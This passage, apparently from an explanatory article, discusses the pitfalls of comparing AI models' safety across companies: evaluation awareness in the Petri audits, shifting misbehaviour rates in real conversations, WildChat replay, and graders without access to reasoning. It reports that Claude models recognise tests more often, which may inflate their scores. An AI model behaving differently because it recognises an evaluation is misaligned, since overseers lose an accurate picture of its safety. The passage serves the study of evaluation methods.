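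Comparing models on identical test items can still be unfair if some models recognise the items as tests more often. Anthropic audits its own models with about 2,400 investigations designed for Claude, and uses 362 from a public version of Petri to compare them with other companies' models. Opus 4.6 consistently scored at or near the top for safety on the public version, but it and other Claude models also showed more evaluation awareness than their rivals. Some of Claude's lead may therefore come from recognising the test, or Claude may just be more likely to mention its suspicions.

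Using real conversations is the best way to avoid a test-like format, but what people ask for keeps changing. OpenAI's researchers tracked misbehaviour week by week and found that the rate for a typical category varied more during a single model's time in use than between one model and the next. Updates to the models' instructions may explain part of that. A developer can remove most of the problem by replaying the same conversations with both models, but this means using older conversations each time.

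Comparing models from different companies is harder, because each company has only its own users' conversations to replay. WildChat, the public collection, gives every model the same starting point, but outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning. When the researchers hid that reasoning from their grader, the average error in forecasting misaligned behaviour was a factor of 3.1 instead of 2.5, a difference that could be due to chance. WildChat's conversations can also end up in training data, like any other published test, because anyone can download them.
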